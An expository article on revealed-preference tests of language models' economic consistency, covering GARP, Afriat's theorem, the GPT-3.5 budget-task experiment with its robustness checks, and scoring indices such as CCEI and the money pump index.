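# Robustness checks on the economic rationality of language models

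## What a revealed-preference test asks of a language model

Revealed preference is a method for inferring a chooser's preferences from what it picks over other options it could have afforded. Economists built the method to study household spending and have since tried it on laboratory volunteers, schoolchildren, monkeys, rats, pigeons and, since 2023, large language models. An experimenter gives the model a budget and the prices of two goods, asks how it would divide the budget between them, repeats the question at other prices, and checks whether all the answers could have come from one fixed set of preferences.

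Early scores were close to perfect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered such questions more consistently than a sample of Americans did. But these scores depend on the answers the model happened to give, the prices it faced and how those prices were described. Judging how much each of these matters requires some knowledge of how the test works.

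### What a choice reveals

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the shopper presumably likes the first at least as much. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace this idea to a 1938 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. The idea was attractive because it let economists study rational choice using observable data alone.

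A bundle $x$ lists a quantity of each good, and $p$ lists the prices. The bundle costs $p \cdot x$, the sum of each quantity times its price. When the chooser takes bundle $x^t$ at prices $p^t$, and another bundle $y$ would have cost no more ($p^t \cdot y \le p^t \cdot x^t$), the choice directly reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $y$. If $y$ would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the chooser could have bought $y$ plus a little more.

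For example, a chooser might have a budget of 100 to spend on two goods. At prices (1, 2) it buys 20 units of the first good and 40 of the second, and at prices (2, 1) it buys 40 and 20, spending the full 100 each time. At prices (1, 2) the bundle (40, 20) would have cost only 80, so the chooser revealed a strict preference for (20, 40). At prices (2, 1) the bundle (20, 40) would also have cost only 80, so the chooser revealed a strict preference for (40, 20). It cannot strictly prefer each bundle to the other, so the two choices contradict each other and count as a violation.

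A set of choices can also be contradictory when no two of them conflict. With three goods and the same budget, suppose the chooser takes F = (25, 0, 25) at prices (1, 2, 3), then G = (25, 25, 0) at prices (3, 1, 2), then H = (0, 25, 25) at prices (2, 3, 1). When the chooser took F, G would have cost 75 and H 125, so the choice shows a preference for F over G but doesn't show how F ranks against H. By the same arithmetic, the chooser prefers G to H and H to F, so the three preferences form a cycle. Economists say that choices indirectly reveal a preference when a chain of direct comparisons leads from one bundle to another, as from F through G to H.

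The generalized axiom of revealed preference, GARP for short, rules out both sorts of contradiction. Write $x^t R\, x^s$ when a chain of any length, a single link included, leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$. GARP then requires

$$x^t R\, x^s \;\Rightarrow\; p^s \cdot x^s \le p^s \cdot x^t .$$

In words, if the choices rank $x^t$ at least as high as $x^s$, then $x^t$ must not have been strictly cheaper than $x^s$ when the chooser took $x^s$. Samuelson's axiom covered only pairs, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950. GARP, which Hal Varian named, is slightly less strict than Houthakker's version because it allows ties. Chen and colleagues used two goods in every task, and they note that with two goods, choices that pass the check on pairs also pass the check on chains. A model that passes such a test has therefore not been tested on a circle like the one through F, G and H.

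### Afriat's theorem

A utility function $U$ gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles the chooser likes better. It explains a set of choices if, on each occasion, no affordable bundle had a higher number than the one the chooser took. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a function giving every bundle the same number would explain any data. Economists therefore also assume that close to any bundle there is another the chooser would like better.

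In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that, for any finite set of choices from budgets, some utility function of this never-satisfied kind explains the choices exactly when they satisfy GARP. Both conditions hold exactly when one can find, for each choice $t$, a number $U^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ such that every pair of choices $s$ and $t$ obeys

$$U^s - U^t \le \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

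These are the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret $U^t$ as the utility of the bundle chosen at $t$, and $\lambda^t$ as the utility of one more unit of money at that choice. The right-hand side is then the extra cost of $x^s$ over $x^t$, converted into utility. So $x^s$ can be better than $x^t$ by at most the utility of the extra money, and it must be worse if it would have cost less.

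In each choice of the two-choice example, the other bundle was 20 cheaper than the one the chooser took. The inequalities then become $U^2 - U^1 \le -20\lambda^1$ and $U^1 - U^2 \le -20\lambda^2$. Adding them cancels the left side and leaves $0 \le -20(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$, which no positive $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$ can satisfy.

If the choices are instead (40, 30) at prices (1, 2) and (30, 40) at prices (2, 1), each bundle costs 100 at the prices where it was chosen and 110 at the other prices. Neither choice then reveals a preference between the two bundles, and setting both $U$s to 0 and both $\lambda$s to 1 solves the inequalities. From those numbers, Afriat's construction gives a utility function equal to the smaller of $a + 2b - 100$ and $2a + b - 100$, where $a$ and $b$ are the quantities of the two goods. At prices (1, 2), the highest utility within the budget is 0, which (40,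 30) attains.

This construction always produces a function that is continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, each extra unit adds no more than the one before), although the theorem assumed much less. The survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) stresses that assuming these properties has the same empirical content as the theorem's weaker assumption, so no set of choices from ordinary budgets can distinguish the two.

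The "exactly when" is the useful part for work on language models. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that experimenters can generate any number of budgets and check a model's answers against each other, without anyone labeling the correct ones. If the answers pass, no further test of the same answers could show that the model is irrational in this sense.

### From a budget to a prompt

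The experiments give a model a budget task, in which it repeatedly divides a fixed budget between goods at different stated prices. Chen and colleagues told the model to act as a human decision maker facing 25 rounds. In the risk version, it had 100 points to invest between Asset A and Asset B, and it would collect the return from only one of them, each with a 50% chance. In each round, they told the model how many dollars a point earned in each asset and asked it to allocate the points. Other versions replaced the assets with money today and money in a month, with payments to oneself and to a stranger, or with meat and tomatoes.

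The prompt gives each asset's return, which determines the prices. If a point earns 1 dollar in A and half a dollar in B, then earning a dollar takes one point in A and two in B, so the model faces prices (1, 2). The bundle (20, 40) corresponds to 20 points in A and 80 in B. When the returns are swapped, the contradictory chooser in the example puts 80 points in A, so both times it puts most of its budget in the asset with the lower return.

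Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reused the risk and stranger versions and published their full prompts, which show how many small decisions are needed to turn the theory into a test. They had to choose a temperature, and they asked for replies in a fixed format that a program could read. They discarded refusals, malformed replies and allocations that did not add up to 100, and continued until they had 25 valid answers.

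Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token that could come next. Temperature $T$ enters when the model turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} .$$

Suppose a model is sampling from only two tokens, and one has a raw score one point higher than the other. At a temperature of 1, the default for the GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues tested, the higher-scoring token is sampled 73% of the time. At 0.3, the default for the DeepSeek model they tested, it is sampled about 97% of the time. At 0 the model always produces the higher-scoring token, and at very high temperatures the two tokens become almost equally likely.

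Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for their main runs and then tried 0.5 and 1. A temperature of 0 makes answers nearly repeatable, but Wang and colleagues note that small numerical differences between graphics chips can still change the output. It also hides how close in probability the second most likely answer was. Users of some newer models can't change the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message in which a GPT-5 model rejects every value except the default of 1, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting. With such models, an experimenter can only ask the same question many times and look at the spread of answers, which is sampling noise.

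A single answer cannot violate GARP, so the experimenter records the prices and the chosen bundle in each of the 25 rounds and tests them as one data set. A program compares each bundle with the other 24 at the prices where the model chose it, for 600 comparisons in all. It then infers indirect preferences from chains of these comparisons and looks for contradictions. The test gives one verdict for the whole set and usually one score, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove the violations. To get a second score, the experimenter has to run all 25 rounds again.

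Putting 25 answers into one data set assumes that one chooser with one set of preferences gave them all. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, observe that if a person's tastes change between two purchases, a contradiction between them does not show irrationality. Recent experiments therefore collect all the choices in one sitting and then carry out one of them at random. A language model's tastes do not drift over time, but it also carries no memory from one separate request to the next. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of linking the rounds. They either put all 25 questions in a single prompt or asked one question at a time, sending the earlier questions and answers along with each new one. With the second method, the model can continue the pattern of its previous answers, so some of the consistency may come from the transcript rather than from stable preferences.

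### What "rational" means here

Papers in this field call a chooser rational when its choices satisfy GARP, or come close, so "rational" here means only "consistent". An investor who puts all 100 points into Asset A in every round, even when B pays ten times as much, passes the test because a utility function that counts only dollars from A would explain those choices. Harbaugh and colleagues saw something similar when they first tried out their experiment, which offered bundles of potato chips and fruit juice, on economics faculty and graduate students. Most of these participants spent everything on one good because they cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they liked. They explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP.

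Passing does not imply selfishness either. Harbaugh and colleagues describe an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which 142 college students divided money between themselves and another person at eight different rates of exchange. Only 9% committed any violation. Many degrees of generosity can produce consistent choices, and so can spite and indifference.

Andrews points out that a model can satisfy all the axioms, and so act on some well-defined beliefs and some utility function, while "both could be terrible". The data also don't settle which utility function it is, since many usually fit the same finite set of choices. A pass makes it reasonable to describe the model's answers as the pursuit of some objective, but it doesn't show that the objective is worth pursuing, which matters a great deal to people who let a model invest for them.

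### Error, options and wording

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the language-model results as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. Some of that sensitivity may reflect real differences between models. Some may come from the test itself, through errors in the recorded choices, small changes in the options, or changes of wording. Any of these can change whether a model passes.

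Economists have worried about error for decades. In an early experiment that Harbaugh and colleagues recount, patients at a psychiatric hospital bought goods from a commissary while researchers varied the prices. Between 5% and 50% of the patients violated the axioms, depending on how one allowed for mistakes in recording the purchases. Even a small error can create a violation. Suppose a chooser with 100 points intends to put 34 in A and 66 in B at prices (1, 2), and the reverse at prices (2, 1). The bundles are (34, 33) and (33, 34), and the choices pass because each bundle would have cost 101 points at the other prices. If the chooser's answers are recorded as 32 and 68 instead, each bundle would have cost 98 at the other prices, and the choices fail. Error can also hide a violation. A chooser who intends 33 and 67 fails by half a point. But in one condition, Wang and colleagues gave the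 models a menu in steps of five points, where the nearest option is 35 and 65, and with those answers the same chooser passes. Sampling noise in a language model's answers can have the same effect as recording mistakes in human data.

The options matter because a contradiction shows up only where budgets cross in the right way. The chooser in the original example puts 80 of its 100 points into whichever asset pays less. If that asset is B in both rounds, at prices (1, 2) and then (1, 3), the chooser buys (20, 40) and then roughly (20, 27). The first bundle would have cost 140 in the second round, which is over budget, so the choices don't contradict each other and the chooser passes. Harbaugh and colleagues found no violation in 62% of their eleven-year-olds across 11 menus of chips and juice, but warned that children who passed this test might well fail a stricter one. The options can also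 cause failures. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a proof that a utility maximiser may violate GARP when goods come only in whole units. Replacing a continuous budget with a short menu therefore changes the test, even for a utility maximiser. Perturbations, which are small deliberate changes to options, prices or recorded choices, help to show whether a verdict depends on such details.

Changing the wording, or framing, of a choice does not change which bundles are affordable. Chen and colleagues, for example, switched from stating how many dollars one point earns to stating how many points it takes to earn one dollar. A chooser with settled preferences would answer both versions alike, but testing each version separately cannot show whether it does. Suppose that under one wording a model takes (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (20, 60) at prices (2, 1), while under another it takes (60, 20) and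 (40, 20) at the same prices. Each pair of choices passes a consistency test by itself. A pooled test, which combines choices made under several wordings, finds a contradiction, because (20, 40) and (40, 20) were each chosen when the other cost less. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between coherence about economic content and invariance to economically irrelevant features, and reports a clear difference between the two in the choices of several models.

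Wording can also cause a failure that has little to do with preferences. A model that misreads an unfamiliar statement of prices may answer inconsistently and fail, then pass when the same prices appear in the usual form. Answers to different prompts can also differ for legitimate reasons. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing only within it, because it is unclear why a model's answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role. A test that pools answers across prompts is fair to a model only if the prompts differ only in how they describe the same choice.

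## The GPT-3.5 experiment and its first robustness checks

Chen and colleagues published the first revealed-preference experiment on a language model in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo budget tasks in a form that many experiments with people use, then varied the temperature, the persona, the way the prompt stated prices and the format of the answer. Changing the temperature or the persona made little difference to the model's consistency, but changing either the price wording or the answer format lowered its average score below that of people.

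### The design

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each run it answered 25 budget tasks in one conversation, all from a single domain: risk, time, social (money for itself or a stranger) or food. The researchers did 100 runs in each domain, for 10,000 answers in total. They drew the prices at random, so that a point bought between 0.1 and 1 unit of each good and at least half a unit of one of them. One good could therefore cost up to ten times as much as the other.

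The prompt told the model to choose what it liked most and to answer in every round. The researchers added the second instruction to prevent replies that an AI cannot make its own decisions. They also asked three comprehension questions in each domain, such as what 90 points in Asset A and 10 in Asset B would return. The model answered them correctly in all 25 trials.

In July 2023 the researchers gave the same tasks to 347 people, a representative US sample from the survey platform Prolific. They randomly assigned each person to the standard wording, the reworded prices or the list of options, with more than 110 people in each group. Everyone made 100 decisions, 25 per domain, and the median participant finished in 30.5 minutes, or about 18 seconds per decision including instructions. Each person received \$6, and one in 30 also got a bonus that usually depended on one of their decisions.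 The food choices were hypothetical and didn't affect pay, and people were least consistent on them, so some of the gap between people and the model may come from haste and weak incentives.

### Near-perfect scores under the standard wording

| Domain | No violation: GPT-3.5 | No violation: people | Average CCEI: GPT-3.5 | Average CCEI: people | Price correlation: GPT-3.5 | Price correlation: people |
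|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95% | 61% | 0.998 | 0.980 | −0.984 | −0.826 |
| Time | 89% | 79% | 0.997 | 0.985 | −0.966 | −0.788 |
| Social | 81% | 52% | 0.997 | 0.967 | −0.951 | −0.681 |
| Food | 92% | 43% | 0.999 | 0.963 | −0.992 | −0.673 |

The model and the people have similar CCEI scores because most people's violations were small. They differ much more clearly in the share with no violations, especially for food. In earlier studies of people, average CCEI scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

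Simulated choosers who picked at random almost always failed the test, violating GARP 99.9% of the time and scoring about 0.72 on average. Andrews accepts that the test had enough power for its purpose, but he expects tests with more goods and more budgets to be harder to pass.

The last two columns of the table check whether the model responded to prices, since a chooser can pass while ignoring them, like the investor who always buys Asset A. Chen and colleagues ranked each run's 25 rounds by the relative price of the two goods and by the relative quantities bought, then correlated the two rankings. A value of −1 means that whenever a good became relatively more expensive, the model bought relatively less of it. The model came close to −1 in every domain. This check is weaker than it seems. A chooser who puts 50 points in each good in every round also gets exactly −1, because 50 points buy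 less of a good when it costs more.

### Much the same preferences in every domain

Since nearly all the runs were consistent, the researchers could fit a utility function to the answers. It has two parameters. The first, $\alpha$, is the weight on one of the goods (in the risk domain, on the better outcome), and the second, $\rho$, measures how readily the chooser switches to whatever is cheaper. Together they determine the share of the 100 points that goes to the first good:

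$$\text{share}_1 = \frac{g}{(p_1/p_2)^r + g}, \qquad r = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad g = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)} .$$

For people as a group, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.513 to 0.735 across the four domains and $\rho$ from 0.330 to 0.981. For the model, $\alpha$ stayed between 0.501 and 0.512 and $\rho$ between 0.466 and 0.520. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's choices show more patience, more concern for others and a weaker preference for meat than people's choices do.

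But patience, generosity and a taste for meat have little to do with one another, so it is odd that $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are nearly the same in every domain. A simpler possible reading is that the model divides its points in proportion to the returns in the prompt. The formula gives this rule when $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both exactly one half, because $r$ and $g$ are then both 1 and the share becomes $p_2/(p_1+p_2)$. When a point earns 0.8 dollars in A and 0.2 in B, the rule puts 80 points in A and 20 in B. The parameters fitted to the four domains predict between about 78 and 83 points in A. The researchers print a sample reply for the social domain with these same returns, and its split was 80 and 20.

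This rule satisfies GARP at any prices because it maximises $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the quantities of the two goods. The model could therefore have achieved its near-perfect scores by applying one numerical rule regardless of what the goods were.

The runs also resembled each other. The researchers built artificial choosers by combining 25 choices drawn at random from different runs. Only 8% to 26% of these artificial choosers violated GARP, depending on the domain, compared with more than 95% of those built from different people's choices. So the 100 runs are more like repeated measurements of one chooser than a sample of 100 choosers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends treating such results as diagnostics of a trained system rather than as evidence that the model has a stable utility function.

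### Temperature, missing answers and personas

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 left the average scores about the same but made the runs differ more. In the risk domain, the standard deviation of $\rho$ across runs was 0.072 at a temperature of 0, 0.128 at 0.5, and 0.112 at 1.

The model also gave more invalid responses, 4.7% at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8% at 1. Chen and colleagues left these out and scored the rest. That is harmless if the invalid responses occurred at random, but not if they tended to occur where the model's choices would have been erratic. If the missing 9.8% were whole runs that would have scored no better than random choice, and the other runs averaged 0.998, the overall average would be about 0.97, below what people scored in the risk and time domains. If single answers were missing instead, the test covered only 22 or 23 choices in a typical run.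 Removing choices can eliminate violations but never add any, so the test became easier as the answers became more random.

Settling this would require knowing which rounds the model refused and how consistent its other answers in those runs were. Wang and colleagues recommend at least reporting the share of invalid answers, which only four of the 12 published experiments they reviewed did.

Chen and colleagues told the model to act as a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, and an Asian or an African American decision maker. Its scores, response to prices and estimated preferences stayed about the same across these personas, although the human participants' scores did vary with age and minority status. The researchers found the model's stability reassuring because it suggests that the quality of its decisions doesn't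 depend on the user's background. It may also mean that the persona never affected the answers, since a model that divides points in proportion to the stated returns would do so under any persona.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a very different result for expert personas. On a similar task, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged only 0.127 as a biotechnology expert and 0.298 as an economist. These figures call for caution because they are far below the score for random choice in the original design, and because Wen gives GPT-3.5 an average of 0.873, whereas the original paper reports at least 0.997. Wang and colleagues also assigned occupations to four other models and found no effect on consistency.

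### Restated prices and listed options

The standard prompt stated a return of 0.8 dollars per point, which the reworded prompt expressed as 1.25 points per dollar. Rounding to two decimals changed a price by at most half a percent. In a separate condition, the prompt listed 11 options from the budget line, each as a pair of payoffs, and asked which was best.

| Domain | Reworded prices: average CCEI | Runs below 0.9 | Price correlation | 11 options: average CCEI | Runs below 0.9 | Price correlation |
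|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.901 | 34% | −0.053 | 0.843 | 51% | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.884 | 48% | −0.116 | 0.908 | 32% | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.698 | 88% | 0.267 | 0.871 | 33% | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.894 | 49% | −0.499 | 0.780 | 55% | −0.533 |

With reworded prices, the model almost stopped responding to price in the risk and time domains. In the social domain, it tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become relatively more expensive, and its average score was slightly worse than random choice. The researchers did not estimate preferences in either condition because they doubted that the answers reflected any sensible utility function.

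People also became less consistent, but by much less. Across the four domains, the rewording lowered the model's average score by 0.154 and people's by 0.027. The list of options lowered the model's average by 0.147 and people's by 0.009. That last drop is too small to distinguish from chance, although separate tests did find a decline in the risk and time domains. Both changes reversed the ranking. People averaged about 0.95 with reworded prices and 0.96 with listed options, while the model averaged about 0.84 and 0.85. The finding that GPT-3.5 was more rational than people therefore holds for only one of the three ways the researchers posed the problem.

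The human results also help to rule out the coarseness of the menu as a cause of the model's lower scores. With only 11 options, even a chooser with stable preferences may have to take something slightly different from what it wants, which can produce violations. But people faced the same menu and their scores hardly changed. The model also put everything into one good more often than it had without the menu, and contradictions between such choices lower the score a lot. If a chooser puts everything into B at prices (1, 2) and everything into A at prices (2, 1), that pair alone brings the score for the whole run down to 0.5.

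All these scores measure consistency within one wording. The researchers' published sample replies give some idea of how much the answers also changed between wordings. With returns of 0.8 dollars for money today and 0.2 for money in a month, the model allocated 75 points to today under the standard wording and 40 under the other. These two answers would not violate GARP even in a test that pooled both wordings, because both use up the same budget and the chooser might be indifferent between them.

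### Familiar phrases and other explanations

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text. Writing about dividing things often mentions a "50-50 split" or an "equal split", so the model may choose the midpoint when prices are stated in an unfamiliar way. Similarly, the phrase "all or nothing" might lead it to choose the first or last option on a list. They describe these ideas as speculative and leave the testing to others.

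An even split can't be the whole explanation. A chooser who puts 50 points in each good every time has a perfect score and a price correlation of −1, and the model had neither. A chooser who always equalises the two payoffs also has a perfect score, but doesn't respond to relative prices. Violations appear only if the model splits evenly in some rounds and does something else in others. Suppose it splits its points evenly at prices (1, 2), buying (50, 25), and puts 80 points in A at prices (1.2, 1.5), buying about (67, 13). The first bundle would have cost 97.5 points in the second round, and the second about 93 in the first. Both are under the 100-point budget, so the two choices contradict each other.

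Testing the conjecture therefore requires evidence from individual answers. The existing data would be enough to count how often the model split evenly under each wording and check whether the contradictions are between those rounds and the rest. For the list of options, a new experiment could shuffle the order. If the model kept picking the first or last option regardless of where the all-or-nothing choices appeared, the cause would be position rather than the phrase.

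It is also unclear whether the reworded prices were unfamiliar. They may be less common in economics experiments, but shops normally quote prices this way, for example as an amount of money per kilo of tomatoes. If familiarity helped, the food domain should have become easier, but its average fell from 0.999 to 0.894. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training text, so outside researchers cannot count how often each phrase appears in it, but they could compare several wordings whose frequency they can measure in public text.

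Another possible explanation is that the model had no room to write out its calculations. When the comprehension questions used the reworded prices, it got the payoffs right, and in the sample replies it wrote out the division (90 points at 1.25 points per dollar makes 72 dollars). In the tasks, it was asked only for the numbers of points. Dividing points in proportion to returns is easy when the prompt includes the returns, but with reworded prices the model would first have had to convert both prices without writing anything down. Letting it write out the conversion before answering would test this.

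Such a test would be particularly useful on current models, many of which reason at length before they answer. Searches up to December 2026 found no rerun of the price rewording on any newer model. When Chen and colleagues summarised the experiment in January 2025, they called for more work on replication and still had results only for GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, repeated the risk and social tasks on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, but their prompts stated prices in the standard way. They also tried a menu, which listed allocations of points instead of payoffs, and the choices GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made from it remained almost perfectly consistent.

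## How inconsistency is scored, and what the scores miss

GARP shows whether a set of choices is inconsistent, but not how inconsistent it is. A chooser that slips once by half a point fails, and so does one that picks at random every time. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, thought this too strict, since consumers are very unlikely to maximise utility exactly and "nearly optimizing behavior" is good enough for most purposes. Economists have devised several scores for how badly a set of choices fails. Experiments on language models usually report the CCEI, which has some odd properties that affect what their results mean.

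### Shrinking the budgets

Afriat proposed the CCEI in the early 1970s. It disregards preferences that rest on small differences in cost. Pick a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and count a revealed preference only if the other bundle would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the chooser spent:

$$p^t \cdot x^s \le e\, p^t \cdot x^t .$$

This is the same as shrinking every budget to $e$ times its size before comparing bundles. The rest of the check stays the same. At $e = 1$ this is ordinary GARP. At $e = 0$ the choices reveal nothing, so any data pass. The CCEI is the point where passing turns into failing:

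$$\text{CCEI} = \sup\{\, e \in [0,1] : \text{the choices satisfy GARP at } e \,\}.$$

The definition uses a supremum rather than a maximum because choices sometimes pass at every $e$ below some threshold but fail at the threshold itself.

Varian describes a binary search for the score. The program tests $e = 1$ and, if the choices fail, tries one half. It then keeps testing the midpoint between the highest value that passed and the lowest that failed. Ten such steps locate the score to within 0.001. In the earlier two-choice example, the chooser bought (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (40, 20) at prices (2, 1), each time spending 100 when the other bundle would have cost 80. These choices fail at 1, pass at 0.5 and 0.75, fail at 0.875 and 0.8125, and pass at 0.78125, so the search closes in on 0.80.

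There is also a way to see the answer without searching. A cycle disappears as soon as one of its comparisons does, and the first to go is the one where the other bundle was cheapest to rule out, meaning its cost was closest to the full budget. The score for the whole data set is that of its worst cycle:

$$\text{CCEI} = \min_{\text{cycles}} \; \max_{\text{links } t \to s} \; \frac{p^t \cdot x^s}{p^t \cdot x^t},$$

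with a ceiling of 1. In the three-good cycle through F, G and H, each bundle would have cost 75 out of 100 when the chooser took the one it preferred, so the CCEI is 0.75. The formula also shows how little of the data the score uses: of the 600 comparisons among 25 choices, the CCEI is the cost ratio in just one.

### Other ways to score the same choices

The money pump index measures how much a trader could extract from an inconsistent chooser. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, describe the trade. Suppose the trader knows what the chooser will buy at each set of prices. At prices (1, 2), the trader sells the chooser (20, 40) for 100 and buys (40, 20) for 80. At prices (2, 1), the trader sells (40, 20) for 100 and buys (20, 40) for 80. The trader's stock of goods is back where it started, and the profit is 40. Since the chooser spent 200 in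 total, the index is 40/200, or 0.20. For a cycle through choices $k_1, \dots, k_m$, with $k_{m+1} = k_1$, the general formula is

$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_i p^{k_i} \cdot (x^{k_i} - x^{k_{i+1}})}{\sum_i p^{k_i} \cdot x^{k_i}} .$$

Most inconsistent data sets contain several cycles, and the economists who proposed the index recommended taking the mean or median over all of them. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) points out that 25 choices can form more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Researchers therefore tend to average only the short ones. Kader's method estimates the full average by sampling. On the grocery purchases of 396 inconsistent households, it gave nearly the same results as using cycles of up to four choices.

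Averaging can also make a chooser look more consistent after it makes another inconsistent choice. In Kader's three-choice example, the first two choices alone have an index of 0.25. Adding the third creates two milder cycles, which lowers the mean to 0.19. Lanier and colleagues instead use the total profit from the most profitable trading plan over the whole data set. They prove that this total equals the least the chooser could have overpaid for the total utility it obtained, whatever its utility function. Their measure is stricter than the other indices, because a trader can sometimes profit from choices that satisfy GARP.

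The Houtman-Maks index counts how many choices one has to discard before the rest satisfy GARP. In the two-choice example, the index is one. It is the easiest index to explain, but Varian (1993), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, objects that it discards a choice even when the violation is tiny.

Varian's index gives each choice a separate number $e^t$, with the numbers set as close to 1 as possible while removing every violation, for example by minimising $\sum_t (1 - e^t)^2$. In the two-choice example, lowering one number to just under 0.80 and leaving the other at 1 is enough, whereas the CCEI lowers both. These numbers show which choices need adjusting, but finding them takes far more computation than the CCEI.

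The minimum cost index is the lowest total cost of removing enough comparisons to leave no cycle, divided by total spending. The cost of removing a comparison is the amount the chooser would have saved by taking the other bundle. In the example, removing one comparison costs 20 out of 200, so the index is 0.10. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) notes that the index depends on both the number and the severity of violations. It also falls as the data set grows, if the added choices are consistent.

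### Near ties and single bad choices

A chooser that buys (33, 33.5) at prices (1, 2) and (33.5, 33) at prices (2, 1) violates GARP, with a CCEI of 0.995. In each round it puts 33 of its 100 points into the cheaper asset and 67 into the other, when the bundle from the other round would have cost 99.5. If it moves one point to the cheaper asset in the first round, it buys (34, 33) instead. That bundle would have cost 101 in the second round, so the violation disappears. This one-point change turns a fail into a pass but raises the CCEI only from 0.995 to 1, which is a good reason to report the CCEI alongside the GARP result.

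Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no continuous index gives a perfect score to all choices that satisfy GARP and only to those choices. In their example, a chooser with a budget of 12 buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). The second bundle would have cost 9 in the first round, so the chooser strictly prefers (4, 4). But (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12 in the second round, so the choices also rank (2, 5) at least as high, which violates GARP. If the first bundle moves even slightly along its budget line towards more of the second good, it costs more than 12 in the second round and the choices pass. A continuous index that gives every passing data set a perfect score must therefore give this failing one a perfect score too.

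The CCEI equals 1 here despite the violation, because shrinking the second budget by any amount removes the tie. Chen and colleagues show that Varian's index behaves the same way, while the Houtman-Maks and money pump indices detect the violation but jump when it appears. They also show that the CCEI's inaccuracy is limited, because when it equals 1, the choices either satisfy GARP or would satisfy it after an arbitrarily small change in the bundles.

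The table shows all five indices for the original pair, the same pair with 23 other choices that add no contradictions, the near tie, and the exact tie.

| Index | Original pair | Same pair among 25 choices | Near tie | Exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Money pump (mean) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| Houtman-Maks: choices to discard | 1 of 2 | 1 of 25 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
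| Varian: efficiency of each choice | 0.80 and 1 | 0.80 once, 1 for the rest | 0.995 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Minimum cost | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The Houtman-Maks index gives the original pair and the near tie the same score. A chooser that contradicts itself in its only two choices gets the same CCEI and money pump index as one that also gives 23 consistent answers.

In real data, too, a single choice can account for a low score. Varian scored the purchases of 38 psychiatric patients over seven weeks in which prices changed. Nine patients violated GARP. The least consistent had a CCEI of 0.81, but when Varian scored each week separately, a single week was responsible. One other week needed an adjustment of 1%, and the remaining five needed none. Across all the patients, only five choices had an efficiency below 0.95.

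A low CCEI alone doesn't show whether a language model's choices were inconsistent throughout or contradicted each other only once. The drop in GPT-3.5's average score when it chose from a list of options could have come from a single contradictory pair of choices in some of the runs, or from many contradictions. Counting how many choices must be discarded from each run to make the rest consistent would help to distinguish the two.

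### What a score of 0.80 means

Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, found at least 70 empirical papers that use the CCEI and argues that most of them misinterpret it by taking a score of 0.80 to mean that the chooser wasted 20% of its income. Waste implies that the chooser could have been just as well off for less money. But if the choices violate GARP, no utility function explains them, so it is unclear what "just as well off" would mean.

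The CCEI doesn't measure how much less the chooser could have paid for the same goods. In one of Echenique's examples, scaled up to a budget of 100, a chooser buys (40, 80) at prices (0.5, 1) and (100, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). At each other's prices, the bundles would have cost 80 and 50. The CCEI is 0.80, which is 20% below a perfect score, but swapping the two purchases would have saved 70 out of 200, or 35%. In the original two-choice example, both figures are 20% only because the two rounds mirror each other.

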